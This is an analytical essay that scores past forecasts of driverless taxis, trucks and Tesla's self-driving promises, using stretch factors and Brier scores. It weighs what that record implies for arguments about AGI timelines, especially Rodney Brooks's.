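# Past forecasts of automation in driving, translation, radiology and robotics, and what they say about AGI timelines

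## The argument from past forecasts, and how to score a forecast

Since the 1950s, engineers, executives and researchers have predicted dates by which machines would drive, translate, read medical scans and do manual work unaided. People now cite these predictions as evidence in the debate over AGI timelines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Sceptics of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon often argue that if experts misjudged when a machine would drive a taxi, there is little reason to trust them about a machine that can do nearly everything.

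How much the record supports that conclusion depends on how strictly one reads the forecasts. Many of the old ones were vague about what exactly would happen, so a lenient reader and a strict one can disagree by ten years about when the same prediction came true.

### Brooks's argument in five premises

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, made the argument most plainly in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019. He started from a remark by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and by then ran Aurora, a driverless-vehicle company. Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Now he expected them to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years, a process that would finish between 2049 and 2069. Brooks took the remark seriously because Urmson was an enthusiast with more than ten years in the field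 and a well-funded company.

Brooks reasoned that any AGI with human-level abilities should be able to drive a car as well as a person does. He therefore treated driving as a lower bound on AGI, and thought it a very low one. He put the argument abstractly in reply to a reader: A is a strict superset of B, and B will take 30 to 50 years, so A will take at least that long. He did not claim that a car needs general intelligence to drive, and his argument doesn't require it, although several readers took him to mean that.

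The forecasts he attacked included a survey at a 2018 conference, in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029. A lower bound of 2049 rules out both. It is much weaker evidence against another forecast he attacked, the average date of 2099 from 18 experts interviewed by the writer Martin Ford. Brooks was one of the 18, and his own answer was 2200. His description of that average as "wildly optimistic" depends on his further claim that driving is a *very* low bound, for which he gives little support in the essay.

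Brooks has also argued from the track record itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him likening the hubris about driverless cars in 2018 to the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI. This argument depends on whether the old forecasts are a fair sample of the mistakes people make about AGI, not on whether an AGI could drive. Forecasters call such a sample a reference class, meaning the past cases they judge similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. If eight of ten comparable forecasts came true at least five years late, the base rate for that degree of lateness is 80%.

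Written out, the two arguments rest on five premises:

1. An AGI could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Driverless cars will take 30 to 50 years, counted from 2019, to become widespread.
3. Most of that wait is a wait for machines that can drive, rather than for factories, permits and customers.
4. People close to a technology have usually named dates for automation that were much too early.
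5. Forecasts of AGI belong in the same reference class as those earlier forecasts.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that AGI will not arrive before a certain date. Premises 4 and 5 only give a reason to expect AGI later than whatever date a forecaster names. Either argument could fail without undermining the other.

### What AGI and transformative AI include

Premise 1 looks like a matter of definition, and definitions of AGI differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, and they warn that their measure does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a well-known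 Google DeepMind framework also treats physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but not as required for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition limited to "cognitive tasks" excludes locomotion and so is hardly general.

The restriction probably does not exclude driving. A car already has its actuators, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts only three controls: steering angle, engine torque and brake pressure. The hard part is seeing what is on the road, predicting what it will do next and reacting in time. Hendrycks and colleagues list visual processing and reaction time among cognitive abilities, so a system that fully met their definition would have much of what a driver needs. The same is true of translating a contract or reading a scan, but not of folding laundry, where the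 hand itself may be the obstacle. Premise 1 therefore has no obvious counterpart for robots that do manual work.

Transformative AI is AI whose economic effect is comparable to that of cheap simulated human experts in every field. An older definition by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, restated in the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Both definitions concern AI's effects, whereas AGI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, refers to what a system can do. A laboratory could therefore build an AGI some years before it had transformative effects outside the laboratory.

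### The driving levels

Arguments about driverless cars lean on a vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard for vehicle engineers that has six levels:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving. |
| 1 | The car steers or controls its speed; the human does the rest and watches the road. |
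| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed; the human still watches the road. |
| 3 | The car does the whole driving task, but a human must be ready to take over when it asks. |
| 4 | The car does the whole task and needs no human to take over, within set limits of place, weather and the like. |
| 5 | As level 4, without those limits. |

Engineers call the limits at level 4 the operational design domain, which might be one neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 4 on another. SAE's own summary, *Automated Driving*, cautions that the levels imply no order of market introduction. A high level also doesn't guarantee good driving, because the levels define who is responsible for the driving task, not how often the car makes mistakes.

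### Three dates in one sentence

Take the sentence "machines will replace drivers by 2030". It could refer to any of three events.

The capability date is when a system first matches competent humans on the task in realistic tests. The deployment date is when paying users first get the task done without a human standing by. The displacement date is when the number of humans employed to do the task falls substantially because of the machine. These dates can be years apart. A car may match good drivers in tests but still meet rare situations in service that the tests missed. A company may sell driverless rides in one district while the number of taxi drivers in the country keeps rising. The dates can also come in a different order. If a machine lets one worker do the work of five, jobs can disappear without full automation, in which a machine does the whole task and no human performs or supervises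 it.

Brooks's argument depends on which date Urmson meant. Let D be the capability date for driving, G the capability date for AGI, and W the year in which driverless cars are widespread. Premise 1 gives G ≥ D, because an AGI that can drive would itself be a machine that can drive. W ≥ D as well, because cars cannot be widespread before they work. But these two inequalities do not determine whether G comes before W. To get from "W is 2049 or later" to "G is 2049 or later", Brooks needs D to be close to W, which premise 3 asserts.

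Urmson's own words give premise 3 rather weak support. A reader commenting on the essay supplied the fuller sentence from an April 2019 interview with The Verge, in which Urmson foresaw small deployments by about 2024, after which the technology would "phase in" over three to five decades. He told Slate much the same that June, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, where he expected robot cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50. In December, in Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019), he expected the first few hundred or thousand vehicles in about five years. Together, these sound like a forecast of early deployment followed by a long spread.

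Brooks rejected that reading. He replied that Urmson clearly meant that level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and that the early services would run only in limited areas, where a car that couldn't handle a situation could stop. Brooks has a point, because a car confined to one suburb has not matched a human driver who can go anywhere. But Urmson doesn't mention level 5 in any of these remarks, and "phase in" more naturally describes a gradual rollout than a wait for an invention.

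*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which Brooks published in August 2026, is in tension with his essay of seven years earlier. In it, Brooks separates the pace of research, of hype, of deployment at scale and of change in the whole economy, and blames bad predictions on people who jump from one to another. He estimates that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to scale up, hardware needs longer, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took over fifty years of continuous use at scale. If those figures are roughly right, one would expect a forecast of about 30 to 50 years until driverless cars are everywhere, even if the cars already drove well. Such a forecast would then tell us little about how hard driving is for a machine, and less about AGI.

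The figures are also relevant to premise 5. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of twenty to fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. His historical examples alone cannot show that he is right, because the dispute is about whether AI belongs in the same reference class.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is scorable if it names an event and a date, so that a stranger could check it later without asking the forecaster what he meant. Elon Musk predicted that within a year a million Teslas would be on the road with hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Brooks's essay then proposed counting the Tesla taxis that, on December 31, 2020, had no human safety driver and drove on regular streets among human-driven cars, carrying members of the public who chose the destination and paid. Brooks forecast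 zero. His criteria are clear even to someone who would have chosen different ones, whereas Musk's prediction doesn't specify who decides that nobody needs to pay attention, or on what evidence.

A forecast is better still if it includes a probability. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 60% chance made a smaller mistake than someone who gave it 90%. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two forecasters would score 0.36 and 0.81, and lower is better. Few public forecasts about automation include a probability, though, so they usually have to be scored by their dates.

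A forecast with a date can still be one-sided. Brooks labels most of his predictions "NET" (no earlier than a given year) and some "BY" (by a given year). A "NET" forecast fails only if the event happens before the given year. In 2018 he predicted that the first permanent colony on Mars would come no earlier than 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now calls his Mars dates wildly optimistic but still expects to mark them "not wrong", which is fair by his rules. But a forecaster can do well on "NET" forecasts by choosing late dates, so a good record on them can't show that he knew when anything would happen.

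For forecasts that name a year, the simplest measure of error is the stretch factor, the actual wait divided by the wait that the forecaster predicted:

stretch factor = (year it happened − year of the forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of the forecast)

A stretch factor of 1 means the event came on time, 2 means the wait was twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means the event came early. The same delay raises the ratio more for a short forecast than for a long one. If the event comes five years late, a forecast of "next year" has a stretch factor of 6, while a forecast of "in 25 years" has a stretch factor of only 1.2. The years of delay are therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

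Suppose an engineer predicts in 2000 that machines will replace wool graders by 2010. In 2010 a scanner matches experienced graders on mixed fleeces from working farms. In 2014 a mill starts paying for wool that the scanner has graded unattended. The number of graders falls by half only in 2020, after the big auction houses have switched. An admirer and a critic of the engineer could each quote a true figure for this forecast by choosing different dates. By the capability date, the engineer was exactly right, with a stretch factor of 1. The factor is 1.4 by the deployment date and 2 by the displacement date, which came ten years later than predicted.

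Many of the forecasts that matter most have no final score yet. These are open forecasts, meaning that the predicted event has not happened, so we know only the minimum stretch factor. Suppose someone predicted at the end of 2016 that something would happen by the end of 2020, and in December 2026 it still has not. Ten years have passed against a forecast of four, so the factor is at least 2.5, and it rises every year. Leaving out such cases would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, since the longest overruns are often still running. If an open forecast is not yet due, the minimum doesn't show whether the forecast was right. For example, less than eight of Urmson's 30 years had passed by December 2026, which gives a minimum of about 0.25.

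The meaning of a forecast's terms can also change before the forecast is scored. When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, a flying car was a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. By 2026, he complains, the term had come to mean an electric helicopter with no wheels. In 2018 "self-driving" meant that a car needed no further human control once it had its destination. People now also apply it to taxis that have no human on board but can call on remote staff for advice or help when stuck. Brooks has kept the original wording of his predictions and marks the doubtful cases separately. It seems right to score a forecast by what its words meant when it was made, and to give both dates where a looser reading would change the date.

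## Driverless taxis and trucks

People in 15 American cities can now summon a taxi with nobody at the wheel, which makes forecasts about driverless taxis unusually easy to learn from. For many of these forecasts, we can measure how late the technology arrived, and most of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as its arrival.

### What the companies promised

In September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law on autonomous vehicles. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said there that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience the technology, which implies a deadline of September 2017. Whether he was right depends on what "experience" means. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that Google's self-driving project had become, invited residents of the Phoenix area to apply for free rides with an employee behind the wheel. On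 a lenient reading, that met Brin's deadline. The more natural reading is a ride with nobody behind the wheel, which Waymo opened to the public in October 2020.

The carmakers set firmer dates. In an August 2016 press release, Ford promised to have a high-volume level 4 car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors, which owned the start-up Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. The same month, Waymo announced that its cars were driving around a Phoenix suburb with nobody in the driver's seat and that it would invite the public to ride in them over the next few months.

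| Forecast | Due | What happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | September 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Ford, August 2016 | End of 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving affiliate, Argo AI, in 2022 and never launched | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | End of 2019 | Cruise charged its first driverless fares in June 2022 | 2.2 |
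| Waymo, November 2017 | About May 2018, reading "few months" as six | October 2020, as above | About 6 |

The ratios vary a lot, but the three forecasts that came true were all between 2.4 and 3 years late. Waymo's ratio is high because the company's promise was only months ahead. The General Motors row is generous to the company, since Cruise started with a few dozen cars that ran only at night, which barely counts as "at scale".

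Waymo's plans for its fleet slipped further. In March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced that they would build up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, enough for about a million trips a day. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Because "up to 20,000" is a maximum, a smaller fleet doesn't strictly contradict the announcement. If it is read as a forecast, however, it was due in about four years and was still unmet after more than eight.

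Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by major executives, which he dates to 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. His verdict is harsher than the results in the table above, presumably in part because he does not accept a car that gets remote help as driverless. The executives also had cars or shares to sell, so their public statements may be weak evidence of what engineers privately expected.

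### From one passenger to 15 cities

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel. Waymo launched a paid service in December 2018 with employees still behind the wheel, and in 2019 it gave a small group of test riders trips without them. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs five years after Mahan's ride, and took more than five years after that to reach a tenth metropolitan area.

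Cruise briefly looked like the leader. According to Brooks, it was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco, and it then opened in several others. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise was not fully open about what had happened and lost the trust of its regulators, without which it could not operate. California suspended its permits, and General Motors halted the service, then disbanded the operation in December 2024.

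Waymo grew quickly after that. In the summer of 2024, Quartz reported that it had passed 100,000 paid trips a week, double the figure of that May. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it had given 15 million rides during 2025, according to its announcement that it had raised $16 billion (Waymo, 2026). It operated in 14 cities in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in 15 at the end of October, with 15 more listed as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

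The number of cities overstates how much of the country Waymo serves. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet at the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, about 50 in Houston, and a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. The Houston cars were spread over some 50 square miles. Waymo is still filling in these areas. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

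Waymo has also kept making forecasts, and they still look somewhat early. In Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the official figure then did not change for eight months, and its median forecast is that Alphabet, Waymo's parent, will report 650,000 in early 2027. In its February funding announcement, Waymo also said it was laying the groundwork for service in over 20 additional cities in 2026, which is an easier goal to meet than starting service there. It had added nine American cities by late October.

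The best public data come from California, where companies must report to the state's utilities commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year before. But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. California's air regulator put the share for human ride-hailing drivers at about 39% in 2018. Waymo's share had been falling as the service matured. Hubbard suggests several reasons for the reversal, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and exploratory driving in new territory, but the data don't show which is right.

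It is not yet clear whether driverless vehicles make money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Still, a company can meet its deployment date while investors pay for much of each ride.

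Driverless cars have not yet displaced taxi drivers. The closest thing to evidence of displacement is a complaint about pay. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay. Atlanta had only a little over 200 Waymo cars at the time, but passengers there book them through Uber's app (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), so the cars compete with human drivers for the same requests. The complaint is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that there are fewer drivers.

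### Safer than human drivers, but still getting stuck

Waymo compared its crash record over 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance. Its cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

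This is Waymo's own analysis, and 270 million miles provide much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, which are far rarer. But modest errors in the benchmark could not explain the whole gap. Within Waymo's service areas, the capability date for driving safely has passed. But a taxi driver also has to keep traffic moving, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure can block a junction and still have an excellent crash record.

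That happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. The local rule is to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo's cars could do this, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. In the statement that Brooks reproduces, Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars stopped while they waited for answers, and where several had stopped, they blocked the junction. Waymo eventually paused the service and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

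Each dark signal was easy to handle on its own, but hundreds of cars met the same rare event at once and all asked the same group of people for confirmation. Human drivers don't fail in this way because each decides for themselves what to do at the junction. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when it was smaller, and it has since changed the software so that cars act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks regards the checks as a debugging feature that should have been removed before the fleet grew.

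Waymo took its cars off all freeways in May 2026. Brooks dates the withdrawal to May 19 and attributes it to a number of safety incidents. The cars began returning at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that California rides fell from 330,400 a week in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, before jumping in September. He links the dip to the freeway pause, although the timing is the main evidence for that. A company that had driven safely on city streets for years still had to stay off freeways, which any licensed driver can use, for about two months. On July 4, Waymo's cars also contributed to hours of gridlock across the north of San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks.

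### Whether remote help disqualifies a car

How one interprets everything above about driverless service depends on how one views remote assistance, in which people elsewhere advise or unblock a car with no human on board. These workers don't steer the car. When a Waymo's software can't determine with confidence what to do, the car sends them its camera images, and a worker answers a question or suggests where on the road to go.

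Brooks describes what was probably such a case outside his house, on a steep street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet, and an empty Waymo coming downhill kept trying to squeeze past. He walked toward the car three times to make it back up. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't going to move and turned around. After a long pause, the Waymo moved to an odd angle, stopped, and then drove away uphill. Brooks infers that a person had finally told it where to go.

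Brooks objects that taxis relying on remote human help are not what companies were promising in 2018, and he says they also fall short of level 4. SAE International's 2021 standard supports him less than he suggests, because it allows remote assistance at level 4, defining it as advice to a car that remains in charge of its own driving. Brooks also argues that driverless taxis were appealing because nobody would have to pay a driver, and that each call for help reduces that saving. He includes the cost of customer-service agents and of gig workers, who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

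How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it was every few miles. In the California data for the third quarter, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and roughly four for every 100 rides. The count covers only stops, so it may miss advice given while a car kept moving, but it would have to miss nearly all the help for "every few miles" to be right.

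Those stops come to about 73 an hour across the state. If each took a worker five minutes (an assumption, since Waymo doesn't publish the figure), about six people working at once could handle the average load for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. On an ordinary day, remote workers therefore do very little of the work a driver would. But a company has to staff for its worst hour, as the blackout showed, and the number of stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters.

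The deployment date therefore depends on whether remote help is allowed, since remote workers stand by, each serving many cars. Driverless taxis with remote help began carrying paying passengers in October 2020, but no large driverless taxi service in the United States runs without it. The 2020 date is more useful for judging the effect on jobs, because needing six people instead of two thousand has nearly the same effect as needing none. The lack of a large service without remote help is more relevant to whether a machine can cope alone with everything a driver meets.

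### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made similar bets about a dozen times, and he lost them all. In a July 2023 post, Christiano (2023) wrote that only Phoenix clearly met the condition, and had done so in 2022.

Christiano's probability in April 2016 was 60%. It fell to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. In hindsight he thought that the evidence available in 2016 had justified 30% to 40%. A forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, and 35% gets about 0.12 (lower is better). A forecast of 10% would have got 0.01, but Christiano argues that it would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He reasons that the date of the tenth city depended on accidents such as the pandemic, and that seven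 years is a long time for a technology to improve. One event can't settle whether he is right, and the dozen bets don't help because they all depended on the same outcome. But the tenth city came within about three years of the deadline, so it's hard to believe that meeting the deadline was never a serious possibility.

Christiano also disputes the common view that experts were wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. He found most people in technology sceptical, and the three he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars were the most sceptical and thought his 50% estimate was crazy. He attributes the reputation for optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. A high valuation doesn't require high confidence, because an investor can sensibly back a project with a small chance of an enormous payoff. His evidence is informal, and people who bet against an optimist are likely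 to be pessimists. Even so, it suggests that executives' announcements don't reliably represent expert opinion.

A reader then asked for a new forecast. In July 2023, Christiano gave a median of two and a half years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities, which meant January 2026. He had first answered two years, but changed it within a minute of posting. In February 2026 Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities by population within city limits, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service had already reached it, so Waymo got to ten that month on either count. The stretch factor is just over 1, which is impressive given that Christiano said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements.

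The February launch was for invited riders only, which complicates the count. In 2023 one of Christiano's readers argued that San Francisco shouldn't count because Waymo and Cruise both kept waiting lists there. Another reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or about to, and with those included the original bets would have missed by much less. The same rule has to apply in both years. If waiting lists disqualify a city, the tenth opened no earlier than August 2026, because Waymo said before the World Cup that it had only 11 markets ahead of that summer's launches, and its posts show that Dallas and Houston didn't open to everyone until August. On that stricter rule, the 2023 forecast has a stretch factor of at least 1.2. For the 2016 bets, measured to the July 2023 deadline, the factor is about 1.4 whether the February or August date is used.

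Christiano gave a median of three and a half years for a harder version, in which the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. That puts his median in early 2027. The service has only 50 cars in Houston, so it will probably meet the harder condition later than that.

### Brooks's dates for driverless taxis

On January 1, 2018, at about the height of the enthusiasm, Brooks published a set of "no earlier than" dates, five of which concern taxis.

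| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020; Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Such services in ten major US cities, over larger areas, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, with cars that nobody else drives |
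| Such services in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities |
| A service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | In dispute |
| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Has not happened |

Brooks did well compared with the executives. His ten-city date was close. He ruled out anything before 2025, and it happened in early 2026. His first date barely holds, and only because a few suburbs are not a major city. His 50-city date also looks safe. Brooks scored it early, in mid-2026, reasoning that Waymo was doubling its number of cities that year and could not then quintuple it in 2027. Waymo in fact tripled the number, from five to 15, but adding 35 more in 14 months would still be extraordinary.

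Only Brooks's date for arbitrary pick-up points is in doubt. A year ago, Waymo already clearly had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of that date. He still leaves the prediction open because there are humans in the loop, and because Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house, whereas Uber and ordinary taxis did so in 2018.

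The first reason has become harder for Brooks to use. When he scored the 50-city prediction, he relaxed his definition to count services with remote operators, though he still excluded taxis with a safety driver in a front seat, which is how he describes Tesla's. Relaxing the definition was fair to his critics because it made the prediction easier to refute. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 date, he could no longer defend it by pointing to remote help.

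The second reason at least concerns the words he wrote. "Arbitrary" should mean wherever the passenger asks, and a car that stops round the corner doesn't fully meet that standard. But a passenger who can travel between almost any two addresses in San Francisco has most of what the prediction described. Brooks was probably right about the prediction's literal wording but several years too pessimistic about its substance. This is the only one of his taxi dates where caution may have made him much less accurate, and his tally of correct dates doesn't show it.

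In a new forecast, Brooks expects Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States by 2036. He considers the rate of human intervention the key measure. Zoox's cars have no steering wheel. At the start of 2026 they gave free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and in the middle of the year Brooks still didn't consider the San Francisco service really open to the public. He thinks that if both companies gave up, nobody else could raise the money to continue.

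### Industry surveys

Surveys partly avoid the bias of picking out memorable quotations. McKinsey, a consulting firm, asked industry leaders in 2021 and again in 2023 when they expected various kinds of automated driving to arrive. The dates given in 2023 were two to three years later on average, at every level of automation. The 2023 respondents expected driverless taxis to be available on a large scale by 2030.

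The surveys were about two years apart, so the expected wait had not shrunk and may have grown. If this happened in every survey, the forecast date would never arrive. But the forecasts slipped just before Waymo's fastest growth, when Cruise was collapsing and investors were retreating. Respondents were also forecasting large-scale service, which depends on money and permits as well as on whether the cars can drive. A receding forecast date is a good reason to add a few years to the next survey's date, but it is weak evidence about whether the technology has stopped improving.

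### Trucks

Many developers expected driverless trucks to come before driverless taxis, since a freeway has no pedestrians and few junctions. In October 2016 Otto, a company that Uber had just bought, sent a truck full of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado freeway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. But a loaded truck at freeway speed takes a long way to stop, so it must detect hazards much further ahead than a city taxi does. It also cannot safely stop in its lane when the situation is unclear. By the end of 2023 Waymo had shelved its trucking programme and TuSimple, another early leader, was leaving the American market.

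Aurora, run by Chris Urmson, was the first company to carry commercial freight on a regular American long-haul route with nobody in the cab. In July 2021 it told investors that it would launch in late 2023. It later moved the date to the end of 2024, then to April 2025, and almost met that last deadline when its trucks began regular runs between Dallas and Houston around the start of May. The delay from the original date was about 16 months, a stretch factor of about 1.5, which is good by the industry's standards. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora did so for a time, and said that the observer would not drive.

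## Tesla and the privately owned car that drives itself

Waymo and Aurora choose the roads their vehicles drive on. Since 2014, Tesla has pursued the harder goal of selling a car that can drive its owner anywhere, even while the owner sleeps. Every year since then, its CEO, Elon Musk, has given a date by which Tesla would achieve this or something close to it.

In the table, the promised wait runs to the end of the year Musk named, unless he was more specific.

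| Statement | What would happen | Due | Promised wait (years) | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | An owner can fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination | 2023 | 9.2 | Not met |
| October 2015 | A Tesla is technically capable of full autonomy | Late 2018 | 3.0 | Not met |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | Late 2017 | 2.0 | Not met |
| January 2016 | An owner can summon the car from across the country | January 2018 | 2.0 | Not met |
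| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York untouched, charging included | End of 2017 | 1.2 | Missed; a coast-to-coast trip apparently followed about nine years after the promise, with people doing the charging |
| May 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 2.0 | Not met |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | 1.2 | Not met |
| February 2019 | The car collects its owner in a car park and drives to the destination with no intervention | End of 2019 | 0.9 | Not met |
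| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 1.7 | None in 2020; about 2,000 registered in Texas by December 2026 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 complete | End of 2020 | 0.5 | Not met |
| January 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | 0.9 | Not met |
| April 2022 | Driving ability equals or exceeds that of humans | End of 2022 | 0.7 | Not met |
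| July 2023 | Full self-driving at level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | 0.5 | Not met |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 1.2 | Texas taxis from January 2026; California taxis still have a driver |
| July 2025 | Driverless taxis for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | 0.4 | Not met |
| July 2025 | Owners in some places can use their cars unsupervised | End of 2025 | 0.4 | Not met |
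| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | 0.9 | Eight cities in two states, with under four weeks left |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 1.1 | Not yet due |

Sixteen of these 18 forecasts have come due, and all 16 missed their dates. As with Christiano's dozen bets, nearly all of them depended on the same question, in this case whether Tesla's software could drive without a person watching it. The record is therefore closer to one forecast that Musk has repeated than to 16 independent ones.

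### How the promised wait changed

In 2014 Musk expected to wait nine years. From 2015 to 2017 he usually said two years, and from November 2018 onwards the median wait in the table is 0.9 years. His predicted date first moved earlier, from 2023 to 2019. Over the next eight years it moved eight years later, from the end of 2019 to the end of 2027.

His first forecast, made in 2014, was also his best. He allowed nine years and 12 have now passed, so its stretch factor is at least 1.3. The stretch factor for his December 2015 forecast is already at least 5.5.

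A forecaster who knew the year self-driving cars would arrive would name that year every time, so the predicted wait would shrink by a year each year. Since 2018, Musk has named roughly the current year plus one. His forecast depends on the current date and not on the true arrival year, so anyone could have predicted his next one in advance.

Such a forecast should change a listener's estimate very little. Every year from 2018 to 2025, Musk said that some version of full autonomy was at most about 14 months away, and it wasn't. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, a standard correction for small samples, gives a 90% chance that he predicts autonomy soon when it isn't coming soon. The chance that he predicts it when it is coming soon can't exceed 100%, so his forecast multiplies the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance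 of success next year should raise that to at most about 11% after hearing him.

A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting the same remaining wait if the event is equally likely to happen in any year, however long people have already waited. But a median wait of one year means an even chance each year, and the probability of eight misses in a row would then have been 1 in 256. Either Musk was very unlucky or the yearly chance was much lower than he implied.

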